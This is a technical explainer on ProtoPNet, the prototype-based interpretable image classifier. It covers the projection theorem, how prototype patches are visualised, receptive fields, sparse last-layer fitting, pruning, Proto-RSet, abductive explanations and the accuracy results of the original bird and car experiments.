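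This sharper argument also needs fewer assumptions. The photograph's nearest patch to a prototype can change, because the distance from the prototype to the nearest patch still changes by at most $s$. The limit $d \le \sqrt{1-\delta}$ is also unnecessary.

Both versions can be checked on the toy network. The prototype moved by 0.1 and the test patch was also 0.1 away, so $s$ equals $d$. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it applies only when a prototype of the correct species moves by no more than about 41 per cent of $d$. The score dropped by 1.35 points, more than the theorem's largest possible limit for one prototype, 0.81. If the prototype had moved only to (0.53, 0.5), the theorem would apply with $\delta = 0.69$. The score would fall by 0.51 points, against a limit of 0.79 in the theorem and 0.52 in the sharper version.

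### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes last-layer weights of 0 between a prototype and other species, but at the first projection these weights are −0.5. The theorem can still be adapted, because weights of 1 and −0.5 give the same probabilities as 1.5 and 0. All the leads, and the limits on how much they can change, are then 1.5 times as large, so the required lead at the first projection is $3\Delta_{\max}$, or between 20.8 and 24.3 points. At later projections, stage three has already changed the weights, and the theorem applies only approximately.

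A more serious problem is that optimising the cluster cost doesn't ensure that projection moves the prototypes only a little. Unlike the term $R_1$ in the 2017 loss, the cluster cost doesn't pull every prototype towards a patch. Chen and colleagues nevertheless write, in summarising the theorem, that optimising this cost assures small moves, and that predictions made with some confidence then don't change.

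Suppose nine prototypes of a species are far from every patch while the tenth is at the centre of a tight cluster. The cluster cost is then nearly zero, but projection moves the nine a long way. At a squared distance of 20 from every patch, a prototype contributes about 0.05 points to any photograph. After projection, it contributes 9.21 points to the photograph that supplied its new vector and a large amount to any photograph with a similar patch. If that patch shows sky, photographs of other species with a similar sky gain points for the wrong species. The theorem's conditions must hold for all 2,000 prototypes, so one such move is enough to make the theorem inapplicable to a photograph.

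The theorem also does not cover the training photographs that supply the prototypes. For such a photograph and its prototype, $s$ equals $d$, which is more than the theorem allows unless both are zero. This is harmless when the prototype belongs to the correct species, because the prototype's score on that photograph rises to its maximum.

The accuracy lost to projection therefore has to be measured. Chen and colleagues' accuracy table lists finished networks, which have also gone through stage three, so it doesn't isolate the effect of projection. Indirect evidence suggests that the loss can matter. According to *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, several successors leave projection out, typically because accuracy improves without it. Other successors change what they show the reader. ProtoConcept, as *This Looks Better than That* (2024) describes it, displays all image patches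 within some radius of a prototype instead of only the nearest one.

### Drawing a prototype

After projection, a prototype corresponds to one cell in the feature map of one training photograph, but a reader needs to see a piece of the photograph itself. Chen and colleagues reason that this should be the piece on which the prototype activates most strongly, and they find it as follows.

1. Run the training photograph through the trained network and take the prototype's activation map.
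2. Enlarge the map to 224 by 224 pixels by bicubic interpolation, which fills in smooth values between the 49 known ones.
3. Find the 95th percentile of the enlarged values, the level that only the top 5 per cent of pixels reach.
4. Draw the smallest rectangle that contains all the pixels at or above that level, and cut it out.

The activation map peaks at the cell that supplied the prototype, where the distance is zero. Five per cent of 50,176 pixels is about 2,500, the area of a 50 by 50 pixel square. This is almost two and a half times the area of the 32 by 32 pixel square that lines up with one cell. The rectangle can be much larger because it has to contain every pixel above the threshold. If a prototype matches both the bird's head and a spot in the opposite corner, the rectangle covers most of the photograph.

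The 95th percentile is computed separately for each activation map, so the procedure always produces a box, even when the map is flat and its best match is weak. A reader can tell a weak match from a strong one only by the similarity score.

The boxes can also mislead about what the network uses. In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) trained ProtoPNet and a related network on birds and cars with the published code. They found that patches obtained by enlarging the activation map can point to the background, giving a false sense of bias, and that other ways of tracing a score back to pixels are more faithful. For example, a box around a branch may suggest that the network recognises the bird by its perch, although the score came mainly from the bird. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* shows a different failure,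 in which an altered input image makes a properly trained ProtoPNet locate prototypes in regions that look arbitrary to a person.

### How much of the photograph one cell depends on

The box is small, but the vector behind it may depend on most of the photograph. Each 3×3 filter combines a cell with its neighbours, and each time the network halves the grid, those neighbours become twice as wide in pixels. By the end of VGG-16's convolutional layers, one cell can depend on a square of 212 by 212 pixels, its receptive field. In a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, this square covers about 90 per cent of the image for the middle cell, but only about 30 per cent for a corner cell, because much of the square lies outside the picture. The average over all 49 cells is 52.5 per cent.

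*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* centres its criticism of ProtoPNet and its successors on this. It reports that the mean receptive field covers 70 per cent of the image for VGG-19 and 100 per cent for most of the backbones these networks use. At 100 per cent, every cell's vector depends on every pixel, so the classifier's arithmetic doesn't justify a box around 5 per cent of them. The paper also objects to the assumption that a cell's place in the grid corresponds to the same place in the photograph. If a layer swapped the rows and columns of the feature map, the enlarged heat map would highlight the wrong part, because the enlargement ignores the network's structure.

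The objection applies most to treating the box as a boundary. Pixels at the edge of a receptive field usually influence the vector less than those at its centre, because fewer paths through the layers connect them to the cell. The box may therefore be roughly in the right place, but pixels outside it may still have affected the vector.

The paper's own network, PixPNet, changes both the backbone and the way heat maps are drawn. Its backbones, some of them cut off at an earlier layer, have receptive fields small enough to correspond to a part of an object. An algorithm computes the exact receptive field of every cell, and PixPNet then gives each pixel in the heat map the highest similarity among the cells whose receptive fields contain it. Each cell's score therefore spreads over exactly the pixels that could have affected it.

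The paper tests the heat maps by starting from a random image and restoring the photograph's pixels one at a time, in order from the heat map's highest-ranked pixel to its lowest. It recomputes the prototype's similarity score after each pixel. With a better map, the score returns to its original value after fewer pixels. The accuracies below are for uncropped bird photographs from CUB-200-2011.

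| Backbone and layer | Mean receptive field (%) | Accuracy (%) | Pixels needed, PixPNet's map (%) | Pixels needed, enlarged map (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7 | 75.3 | 13.0 | 84.1 |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5 | 79.8 | 32.0 | 55.5 |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4 | 80.1 | 43.4 | 92.9 |

PixPNet's maps recover the score with far fewer pixels in all three cases. This is good evidence that the enlarged map ranks pixels poorly. It doesn't show that people recognise the highlighted parts more easily, and the paper calls for studies with human participants.

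In the table, accuracy is about 5 points lower with the smallest receptive field than with the largest. PixPNet's most accurate version, with a ResNeXt backbone, reached 81.8 per cent, but its mean receptive field is 100 per cent, so the exact receptive field of every prototype is the entire photograph.

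## Stage three: the sparse last layer, repeated cycles and pruning

Projection replaces every prototype with a real latent patch, which changes the similarity scores. The last layer still has its weights from stage one, 1 for a prototype's own species and −0.5 for every other. Stage three fits these weights to the new scores and changes nothing else in the network.

Chen and colleagues choose the weights that minimise

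$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{CrossEntropy}_i \;+\; \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \sum_{j:\,p_j\notin P_k}|w_{kj}|$$

where $w_{kj}$ links prototype $j$ to species $k$ and $P_k$ is the set of prototypes of species $k$. The second term is an L1 penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values times a constant $\lambda$. It covers only the 398,000 off-class weights. The 2,000 own-class weights carry no penalty.

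### Why the problem is convex

The backbone, the add-on layers and the prototypes no longer change, so each training image reduces to a fixed list of 2,000 similarity scores $a_1, \dots, a_m$. The logit of species $k$ is $v_k = \sum_j w_{kj}a_j$, and the cross-entropy of an image of species $y$ is

$$\log\sum_k e^{v_k} - v_y$$

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Cross-entropy is the log-sum-exp of the logits, which is convex, minus the logit of the correct class, which is linear. The logits are linear in the weights, so the cross-entropy is convex in the weights. The absolute value is also convex, because its graph is a V, and a sum of convex functions is convex.

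The stage-three loss is convex, so it has no poor local minima where gradient descent could get stuck, and two runs from different starting weights approach the same lowest loss. Stage one has no such guarantee, because its weights act through many layers and a maximum. Apart from its selective penalty, the stage-three problem is multiclass logistic regression. According to Chen and colleagues, stage three improves accuracy further without changing the latent space or the prototypes.

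### How the L1 penalty produces zeros

The slope of $\lambda|w|$ is $\lambda$ however small the weight is, whereas the slope of a squared penalty $\lambda w^2$ shrinks to zero with the weight. Suppose the cross-entropy depends on one weight as $\tfrac12(w-w_0)^2$ when all other weights are held fixed, so $w_0$ is its best value without a penalty. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the weight settles as follows.

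| Best value without a penalty | With the L1 penalty | With a squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0 | −0.042 |
| −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.25 |

The L1 penalty sets the weak link's weight to zero and reduces the strong link's weight by 0.1. The squared penalty shrinks both weights but leaves them nonzero. These results hold at the exact minima. Ordinary gradient steps tend to overshoot zero and hover around it, so Chen and colleagues describe the off-class weights as approximately zero.

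Stage three pushes the off-class weights toward zero because a negative one represents reasoning of the form "this bird is of species A because it is not of species B". Exclusion is a legitimate way to identify a bird, but with 200 species it produces a very long explanation. Suppose that ten prototypes of a species each score 3 on a photograph and that the other 1,990 each have a nearest patch at a squared distance of 4, which gives a score of about 0.22. With a weight of 1 on its own prototypes and −0.5 on the others, the species gains 30 points and loses about 222, so the explanation would consist mostly of small deductions for resembling other species.

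The network can drop the negative off-class weights without changing any prediction. The stage-one weights, 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for every other class, give exactly the same probabilities as 1.5 and 0, and the second pair has no L1 penalty. After this shift, an off-class weight stays away from zero only if it lowers the cross-entropy by more than it adds to the penalty.

"Sparse" here describes the weight matrix. All 2,000 prototypes remain, ten for each species. Sparse weights are also not necessarily exactly zero. *Beyond L2*, a 2026 paper, describes traditional ProtoPNets as dense, with every prototype slightly influencing every class.

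### The whole schedule

The three stages fit together as follows. The learning rates are those that Wang and colleagues used when they followed ProtoPNet's procedure.

1. Load a backbone with ImageNet weights, give the add-on layers and prototypes random values, and set the last layer to 1 and −0.5.
2. Warm up for five epochs, training only the add-on layers and the prototypes at a rate of 0.003.
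3. Train the backbone, the add-on layers and the prototypes jointly, with a rate of 0.0001 for the backbone and the last layer fixed. In ProtoPNet's original schedule, a joint phase lasts ten epochs.
4. Project every prototype onto the nearest latent patch of its own species.
5. Fit the last layer alone, with the L1 penalty.
6. Return to step 3 and repeat steps 3 to 5 as often as needed.
7. Stop after a step 5, never after a step 3 or 4.
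8. If desired, prune the prototypes and fit the last layer once more.

Chen and colleagues set the last-layer weights to 1 and −0.5 only before the first joint phase, so later joint phases start from the fitted weights. *Beyond L2* reports totals of 30 to 100 epochs for networks trained in 2026, with periodic prototype projections during the main training.

Each return to step 3 undoes the projection. Suppose that a prototype and its source patch are both at (0.6, 0.5). One gradient step might move the prototype to (0.61, 0.5), and the changed filters might move the patch to (0.59, 0.5). With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the prototype's score on its own source photograph falls from 9.21 to 7.60. The photograph next to the prototype on a scoring sheet would then only approximate the vector that the network uses, which is the weakness of the 2017 design. A usable network therefore needs a projection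 after the last joint phase.

The last layer also needs to be fitted after that projection, because its existing weights suit the scores from before the prototypes moved. Fitting it can recover some of the lost accuracy without moving a patch or a prototype, so every prototype remains identical to its patch.

Repeating the cycle may also help prototypes that stage one leaves far from every patch. The first projection moves them onto real patches, so the cross-entropy can begin to adjust them in the next joint phase.

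### Pruning

Some prototypes end up on patches that do little to identify the species. Chen and colleagues found that the training patches nearest to each prototype generally show the same thing and mostly come from the prototype's own species. When the nearest patches come from several species, the prototype usually shows background, and pruning removes it.

The pruning rule keeps a prototype if a minimum number of its nearest training patches come from its own species. Both that minimum and the number of patches inspected can be set. By default, *ProtoPNet ICW1*, a later adaptation of the code, inspects six patches and requires at least three from the prototype's species.

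The instructions in Chen and colleagues' code package allow pruning only after projection. Each prototype then coincides with a patch of its own species, so one of its six nearest training patches is certain to come from that species, and only two of the other five must match for the prototype to avoid pruning.

- If a patch of sky looks the same in photographs of all 200 species, each of the other five neighbours has a 1 in 200 chance of coming from the right species. The prototype survives about once in 4,000 cases.
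- If a patch of sea appears equally often in photographs of two albatross species and in no others, each neighbour has an even chance, and the prototype survives about 81 per cent of the time.

The pruning rule removes background that many species share but often keeps background that is typical of one or two. It can also remove a good prototype. If several sparrow species have nearly the same wing, a wing prototype for one of them has neighbours from all of them, and the rule can't distinguish it from a prototype of sky. Tuning the threshold would not fix either error, because the rule uses only the species labels of the patches, not what they show.

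Pruning removed 666 of the 2,000 prototypes in Wang and colleagues' VGG-19 version of ProtoPNet. That left an average of between six and seven per species, but the number varies by species. The theorem on projection assumes the same number for each, so it no longer applies as stated.

Pruning a prototype removes its term from every class's logit, so the pruning script ends with 100 more iterations of last-layer fitting. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this refitting in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*. They removed an average of 81 prototypes from a bird-classifying ProtoPNet deliberately trained on photographs with added coloured squares. Setting these prototypes' weights to zero lowered validation accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, but refitting the last layer reduced the drop to 0.6 points. Those prototypes had learned the squares, so the figures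 are only a rough guide to how much accuracy is lost by pruning background prototypes.

### Many equally good last layers

Donnelly and colleagues use the convexity of stage three to remove prototypes without refitting the last layer each time. Their method, Proto-RSet, describes all the last layers that are nearly as good as the best one. The set of all nearly optimal models for a problem is called its Rashomon set. Computing this set for an entire ProtoPNet is infeasible because the backbone has too many weights and the loss isn't convex in them, so Proto-RSet freezes the backbone and the prototypes and lets only the last layer vary.

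The method first finds the best weights $w^*$ by gradient descent. It then approximates the loss around $w^*$ by a quadratic function. The slope at the minimum is zero, so only the curvature remains, and the weights with a loss of at most $\theta$ are those that satisfy

$$\tfrac12\,(w-w^*)^T H\,(w-w^*) \;\le\; \theta - \ell(w^*)$$

Here $\ell(w^*)$ is the lowest loss, and the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how fast the loss rises in each direction. The solutions fill an ellipsoid centred on $w^*$.

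A Hessian for 400,000 weights has 160 billion entries. Donnelly and colleagues therefore set all the off-class weights to exactly zero, which leaves 2,000 weights and 4 million entries. They report that this cuts storage from 5.12 terabytes to 128 megabytes, but these figures match the number of bits, not bytes. At four bytes per entry, storage falls from 0.64 terabytes to 16 megabytes, which is still a factor of 40,000. Stage three already pushes off-class weights toward zero, and fixing them at zero means that a prototype can only add points to its own species.

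Removing a prototype means requiring its weight to be zero, which intersects the ellipsoid with a plane. The intersection is also an ellipsoid, so the user can remove another prototype in the same way. If the plane does not intersect the ellipsoid, every good last layer needs that prototype, and the software reports this.

An example with two prototypes shows why this differs from deleting a row. Suppose that the best weights are (1, 1), that the loss may rise by at most 0.2, and that the Hessian has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, because the two prototypes tend to score high on the same photographs. Setting the first weight to zero and leaving the second alone raises the loss by 0.5, which exceeds the limit. If the second weight also rises to 1.8, the loss increases by only 0.18, so the first prototype can be removed. If the off-diagonal entries were 0, changing the second weight could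 not compensate for the removal, and the first prototype would have to stay. In a real network, Donnelly and colleagues saw the weight of one prototype roughly double after they removed another, although the two were fairly different.

They tested the method on birds, cars and dogs with six backbones each, using networks with cosine similarity. Computing the ellipsoid took less than 20 minutes in each of the 18 settings. They then removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes one after another, and test accuracy held steady. Each removal took no more than a few seconds. Deleting the prototypes outright and re-optimising the remaining weights also preserved accuracy, so the method's advantage over that approach is speed.

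In a user study, 31 people recruited online looked for the prototypes that had learned the coloured squares. They took 33.6 minutes on average, including 2.1 minutes of computation. ProtoPDebug, an earlier method that retrains the network, needed 93.7 minutes of computation for the same removals. Accuracy fell by 0.5 points with Proto-RSet and rose by 0.8 with ProtoPDebug, but the ProtoPDebug results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points. Refitting the last layer took 8.4 minutes and lowered accuracy by about as much as Proto-RSet did. However, it only penalised the use of removed prototypes, so some kept a noticeable weight.

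A classifier for seven kinds of skin lesion had 21 distinct prototypes, and Donnelly and colleagues judged that ten of them either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. They removed nine, and test accuracy went from 70.4 to 71.0 per cent. Proto-RSet warned that the tenth could not be removed, and when the researchers removed it along with the other nine, accuracy fell to 57.9 per cent. The warning was correct, but it shows only that the network depends on the prototype. If a network depends on a prototype that seems to match an area beside the lesion, that is a reason to distrust the backbone, which Proto-RSet does not change.

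The guarantee covers only the loss on the training images, and it depends on a quadratic approximation that becomes less accurate further from $w^*$. The test accuracies are therefore better evidence that the approximation is good enough. When no acceptable last layer meets a user's demands, Proto-RSet can add random latent patches from the training images as prototypes and recompute the ellipsoid.

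### What a scoring sheet proves

The three printed rows of the woodpecker's scoring sheet were not enough to guarantee that the red-bellied woodpecker would win. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) asked how many rows are enough to guarantee the prediction. They call an explanation abductive if the model assigns the same class to every image that fits it.

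Their example is a network with two classes, emperor penguin and royal penguin, and five prototypes.

| Prototype | Weight, emperor | Weight, royal | Score, image 1 | Score, image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
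| **Total, emperor** | | | **47** | **137** |
| **Total, royal** | | | **115** | **115** |

An explanation that shows only the highest row is accurate for both images but doesn't determine the class. It is "royal beak, score 8" in both cases, yet the network classifies the first image as a royal penguin and the second as an emperor.

In the row-by-row algorithm, no unlisted score can exceed the lowest score listed so far. If only "royal beak, 8" is listed, the other four prototypes could each score up to 8, and the emperor penguin could win. Adding "emperor neck patch, 3", which is evidence for the losing class, limits the remaining three to 3. In the worst case the emperor then gets 81 points and the royal penguin 95, so two rows are enough to establish the prediction.

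Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet per data set, starting with ten prototypes per class, and counted the rows needed. The table gives the averages.

| Data set | All predictions | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 8.8 | 8.8 | no result |
| Stanford Cars | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pet | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
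| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |

On birds, an explanation that guarantees the prediction needs about 12 per cent of the 2,000 prototypes, or about 240, which is far more than anyone would read. Wrong predictions need longer explanations, presumably because the winning class leads by less. Soria and colleagues suggest using the length of the explanation as a sign of uncertainty.

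They conclude that nearly all the original ProtoPNet explanations, which have about ten rows, are misleading. The averages don't support "nearly all" in every case. The average for correctly classified cars is 12.3 rows, so ten may well be enough for many of them. The algorithm also assumes that every unlisted prototype could reach the ceiling at once, even if no photograph could produce that combination. The row counts are therefore sufficient, but a method that excluded impossible combinations might need fewer rows.

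Soria and colleagues tried this with the triangle inequality. If a patch lies at a distance of 0.1 from one prototype, and a second prototype lies 0.6 from the first, the patch must be between 0.5 and 0.7 from the second. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, its score there is between 1.11 and 1.61, so the explanation doesn't have to list that score. However, the explanation must now refer to individual cells of the feature map, so it consists of pairs of a cell and a prototype, up to 98,000 for a bird photograph. In a random sample of five photographs per species, explanations of correct predictions needed 671 pairs on average, and those of incorrect predictions needed all 98,000. A second geometric method, which encloses each patch in a shrinking sphere, exceeded the two-day time limit on some of the higher-resolution data sets.

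The 2026 extension, *Beyond L2*, applies the calculation to networks with other similarity measures. It reports the following results for CUB-200-2011, obtained with the row-by-row method.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Rows needed (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9 | 314 ± 218 |
| ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes | 81.4 | 95 ± 211 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5 | 67 ± 44 |
| TesNet | 86.8 | 58 ± 156 |
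| PIP-Net | 82.7 | 18 ± 38 |

ProtoPNet needed 239 rows in the first paper and 314 here at almost the same accuracy, so the count seems to vary noticeably between trained networks. For three of the successors, the standard deviation exceeds the mean, which implies that some photographs need very long explanations. The networks also differ in their total number of prototypes, so ProtoPool's 67 rows are about 30 per cent of its prototypes, while TesNet's 58 are only about 3 per cent.

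*Beyond L2* credits PIP-Net's short explanations to a last layer with few non-zero weights, none of them negative. ProtoPNet's stage three does not fully achieve this, which matters when an explanation must guarantee the prediction. If a rival species has a weight 0.005 larger than the winner's for half of the 1,980 prototypes that belong to neither, these 990 differences can add up to 4.95 times the maximum similarity score to the rival's total relative to the winner's. That is about half as much as the rival's own ten prototypes can add at weights close to 1. A person reading the explanation can ignore such small weights in practice, but a proof has to include them. *Beyond L2* tested all the networks before any pruning, which would shorten the explanations by leaving fewer prototypes to rule out.

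## What the 2018 and 2019 experiments measured

Chen and colleagues' experiments mostly measured accuracy. They tested whether a network that classifies by prototypes makes more mistakes than an ordinary network with the same convolutional layers. They made this comparison in June 2018, November 2018 and 2019, with a different design each time, and got different answers.

### The two preprints of 2018

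In June 2018, Chen and colleagues described a small network with only 30 prototypes, none of which belonged to a particular class. They trained it from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and it correctly classified 89.58 per cent of the 10,000 test images. When they replaced the prototype layer with 30 ordinary filters of the same shape, the network reached 89.30 per cent, a difference of 28 images that chance alone could easily produce. Each figure is the highest test accuracy that the network reached in their experiments, so the test images helped to select it.

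The researchers adapted their convolutional layers from a design with a published accuracy of 92.75 per cent, but they could not replicate that result, and the source code was not available. Both networks scored about three points below that figure, so their nearly equal scores are weaker evidence that prototypes do not reduce accuracy.

The 2018 experiments also included a network trained on ten bird species from CUB-200-2011, with 300 training and 289 test photographs. It classified 220 of the test photographs correctly, or 76.12 per cent. The 2018 paper gives no result for an ordinary network on this task. A 2019 result of 76.1 per cent is almost the same, but it is for all 200 species, a much harder problem.

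The November 2018 version introduced the network with 2,000 prototypes and the VGG-16 backbone, and tested it on all 200 species.

| Photographs | ProtoPNet (%) | Ordinary VGG-16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 71.4 | 70.4 |
| Cropped to the bird | 74.5 | 76.4 |

CUB-200-2011 has about 5,800 test photographs, so chance in which photographs were included makes each accuracy uncertain by a little over half a percentage point. The one-point lead on full photographs is therefore hard to distinguish from a tie, while the 1.9-point deficit on cropped photographs is more likely to be real.

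The same version included an experiment on mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. ProtoPNet had an accuracy of 82.6 per cent and an AUROC of 0.86, against 84.0 per cent and 0.89 for the ordinary network. The AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive image higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Chen and colleagues dropped this experiment from the published paper and replaced it with one on car models. They motivate the method with fields such as radiology, where a doctor needs to check the reasoning behind a decision, but in the 2019 paper they test it only on birds and cars. Their one medical result was slightly unfavourable, though not by enough to rule the method out.

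### Six backbones on cropped birds

The 2019 experiment was much more thorough. Chen and colleagues cropped every photograph to its bounding box, a rectangle around the bird that comes with the data set. They built ProtoPNets on six backbones and trained each three times. The baselines, which were ordinary networks, trained on the same augmented crops, so the extra training images could not explain a difference in accuracy. The figures below are the percentages of test photographs that the networks classified correctly, and the number after ± shows how much the three runs varied.

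| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 ± 0.2 | 74.6 ± 0.2 | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 ± 0.2 | 75.1 ± 0.4 | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 ± 0.1 | 82.3 ± 0.3 | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 ± 0.3 | 81.5 ± 0.4 | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 ± 0.2 | 80.5 ± 0.1 | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 ± 0.3 | 82.2 ± 0.2 | −2.1 |

ProtoPNet was more accurate than the baseline with both VGG backbones, clearly less accurate with both ResNets and with DenseNet-161, and practically equal with DenseNet-121. On average, its accuracy was 0.8 percentage points lower. Chen and colleagues call the two kinds of network comparable because the drop in accuracy is never more than 3.5 points. Whether a drop of that size is small depends on the use. With ResNet-152, ProtoPNet misclassified 22.0 per cent of the photographs and the baseline 18.5 per cent, which is about 19 per cent more mistakes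 for ProtoPNet.

Someone who only wants the best classifier would compare the best network in each column instead of going row by row. The best network is DenseNet-121 for ProtoPNet, at 80.2 per cent, and ResNet-34 for the baselines, at 82.3 per cent. By that comparison, choosing a model with built-in explanations in 2019 meant losing about two points of accuracy, or making roughly 120 more mistakes on the test set.

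The VGG-16 row also shows how much these gaps depend on the training recipe. On cropped photographs, ProtoPNet was 1.9 points behind the ordinary VGG-16 in November 2018 and 1.5 points ahead in 2019. The preprint's network for crops took larger images and had 2,400 prototypes, but the baseline's accuracy changed too, so a difference of one or two points is weak evidence about the prototypes themselves. Each row compares two complete training procedures, because ProtoPNet also has its own loss terms, projection step and staged schedule. The original design can also exceed its 2019 accuracy. *This Looks Better than That* later brought it up to state-of-the-art accuracy with a different similarity measure and systematic tuning.

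### Adding several networks together

Chen and colleagues got their highest accuracies by adding the logits of three separately trained ProtoPNets. On cropped birds, a combination built on VGG-19, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 reached 84.8 per cent, compared with 80.2 for the best of the three alone. On full photographs, networks built on VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 scored 72.7, 74.4 and 75.7 per cent separately. Together they reached 80.8 per cent, making about a fifth fewer mistakes than the best single network. Presumably the three networks tend to err on different photographs, so when one is wrong the other two often outweigh it.

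The combination is still a scoring sheet. If $a_j^{(r)}$ is the similarity score of prototype $j$ in network $r$, and $w_{kj}^{(r)}$ is its weight for species $k$, the combined logit is

$$v_k = \sum_{r=1}^{3}\ \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_{kj}^{(r)}\, a_j^{(r)}$$

Adding the three networks' logits again gives only a sum of similarity scores times weights, so a person can list the rows of the three score sheets together and add up the points. Adding the softmax probabilities instead would not give such a sum, because each probability depends on the logits of all 200 species.

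Combining three ProtoPNets makes the sheet three times as long, with 6,000 prototypes, 30 for each species. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* measures the size of an explanation by counting its scores and weights. The complete explanation of one class's logit has 4,000 of these in a single ProtoPNet and would have 12,000 in a combination of three. Even a reader who looks only at the winning species' prototypes has 30 comparisons to judge, and several may show the same head, since the three networks learn their prototypes independently.

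The rows are also harder to compare with one another. Each network has its own latent space, so a similarity of 4 in one may not mean the same closeness as a 4 in another, and a network with larger gaps between its logits has more influence on the total. If three networks give species A 20, 10 and 11 points and species B 14, 12 and 13, A wins by 41 to 39, although two of the three score B higher. The reader can check the addition but can't tell from the sheet whether the network with the widest gap should have more influence.

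Chen and colleagues compared the 84.8 per cent with published results for other deep networks and concluded that it was on a par with some of the best that also used cropped images. However, adding the logits of several networks also improves the accuracy of ordinary networks, and the 2019 results don't include a combination of the baselines, so the six rows above remain a fairer test of how much accuracy is lost by using prototypes.

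The car experiment used Stanford Cars, a data set of 196 car models, and a training procedure similar to the one for birds. Single ProtoPNets came within 3 percentage points of their baselines' accuracy, and a combination of three reached 91.4 per cent. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* reports 87.4 per cent for a single ProtoPNet with VGG-19. RA-CNN, an attention model that zooms in on parts of the image, reached 92.5 per cent. These results show that the method works beyond birds, though car images, like bird images, suit ProtoPNet especially well because each shows one object with the same few parts.

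### Five, ten or fifteen prototypes per species

All three NeurIPS reviewers asked Chen and colleagues about the number of prototypes per class. One remarked that people probably look at fewer than ten regions when they identify something. Chen and colleagues replied that ten prototypes per class should be enough to capture a variety of bird parts, or the different views of a car, and they tested other numbers with VGG-16.

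| Prototypes per species | Total | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 72.4 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 76.1 |
| 15 | 3,000 | 76.2 |

Increasing the number of prototypes per class from five to ten raises accuracy by 3.7 points. Increasing it from ten to fifteen adds 0.1 points, which is about six photographs and less than the variation between runs. Ten is a sensible choice for this network, though some readers may accept the lower accuracy of five in exchange for a five-row sheet.

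The experiment covers only one backbone and doesn't show why accuracy levels off. The photographs may contain no more than ten useful parts per species, or the additional prototypes may have been near-copies of the others, which stage one doesn't prevent. Wang and colleagues' later network did best with 40 prototypes per species on uncropped photographs, which suggests that the plateau is specific to this experiment's set-up. The accuracies were also measured on the test set, so using them to choose the number of prototypes would mean tuning the network on test data.

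### What lies near a prototype

Chen and colleagues examined whether the latent space is organised in the way that "this looks like that" suggests, which accuracy doesn't show. They found the prototypes closest to a given test photograph and, for a given prototype, the closest image patches in both the training set and the test set.

The June 2018 version of "This Looks Like That" describes a search for the five nearest training patches and the five nearest test patches to each of the CIFAR-10 network's 30 prototypes. The patches nearest a prototype of a side-facing horse mostly showed side-facing horses. The patches near each prototype came from different individual animals or vehicles, with somewhat different colours and viewing angles, so they were not just near-duplicates of one photograph. In the 2019 bird examples, the prototypes closest to a test photograph belonged to the right species.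 The patches closest to a prototype generally showed the same part of the bird, and pruning uses the exceptions to identify prototypes to remove.

The cluster and separation costs train the network to place training patches near prototypes of their own species, so finding them there is expected. The test patches are more informative because they come from photographs the network was not trained on, and they were still close to suitable prototypes.

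Chen and colleagues judged the likeness by eye, though, and did not count how often the neighbours of a prototype showed the same part. Their search also looked only at the patches nearest a prototype, so it could not reveal similar-looking patches that lie far from it. The JPEG test in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* showed that patches which look alike can lie far apart. In one network, the five nearest neighbours of a wing prototype may all be wings even though a compressed copy of the same wing lies outside its neighbourhood.

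### The effect of cropping

Chen and colleagues trained some networks on full photographs, which allows a rough estimate of how much the bounding boxes helped. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Backbone | Cropped | Full | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 72.7 | 5.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 74.4 | 5.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 75.7 | 4.4 |

Without the bounding boxes, accuracy drops by more than any gap between ProtoPNet and its baseline. Photographs taken in the field have no boxes, so the accuracy on cropped images is that of a system that needs a human or a separate bird detector to locate the bird first. Chen and colleagues correctly stress that their network learns from image-level labels without part labels, but the boxes are a further kind of annotation, and in June 2018 they were still pointing out that their network did not use them.

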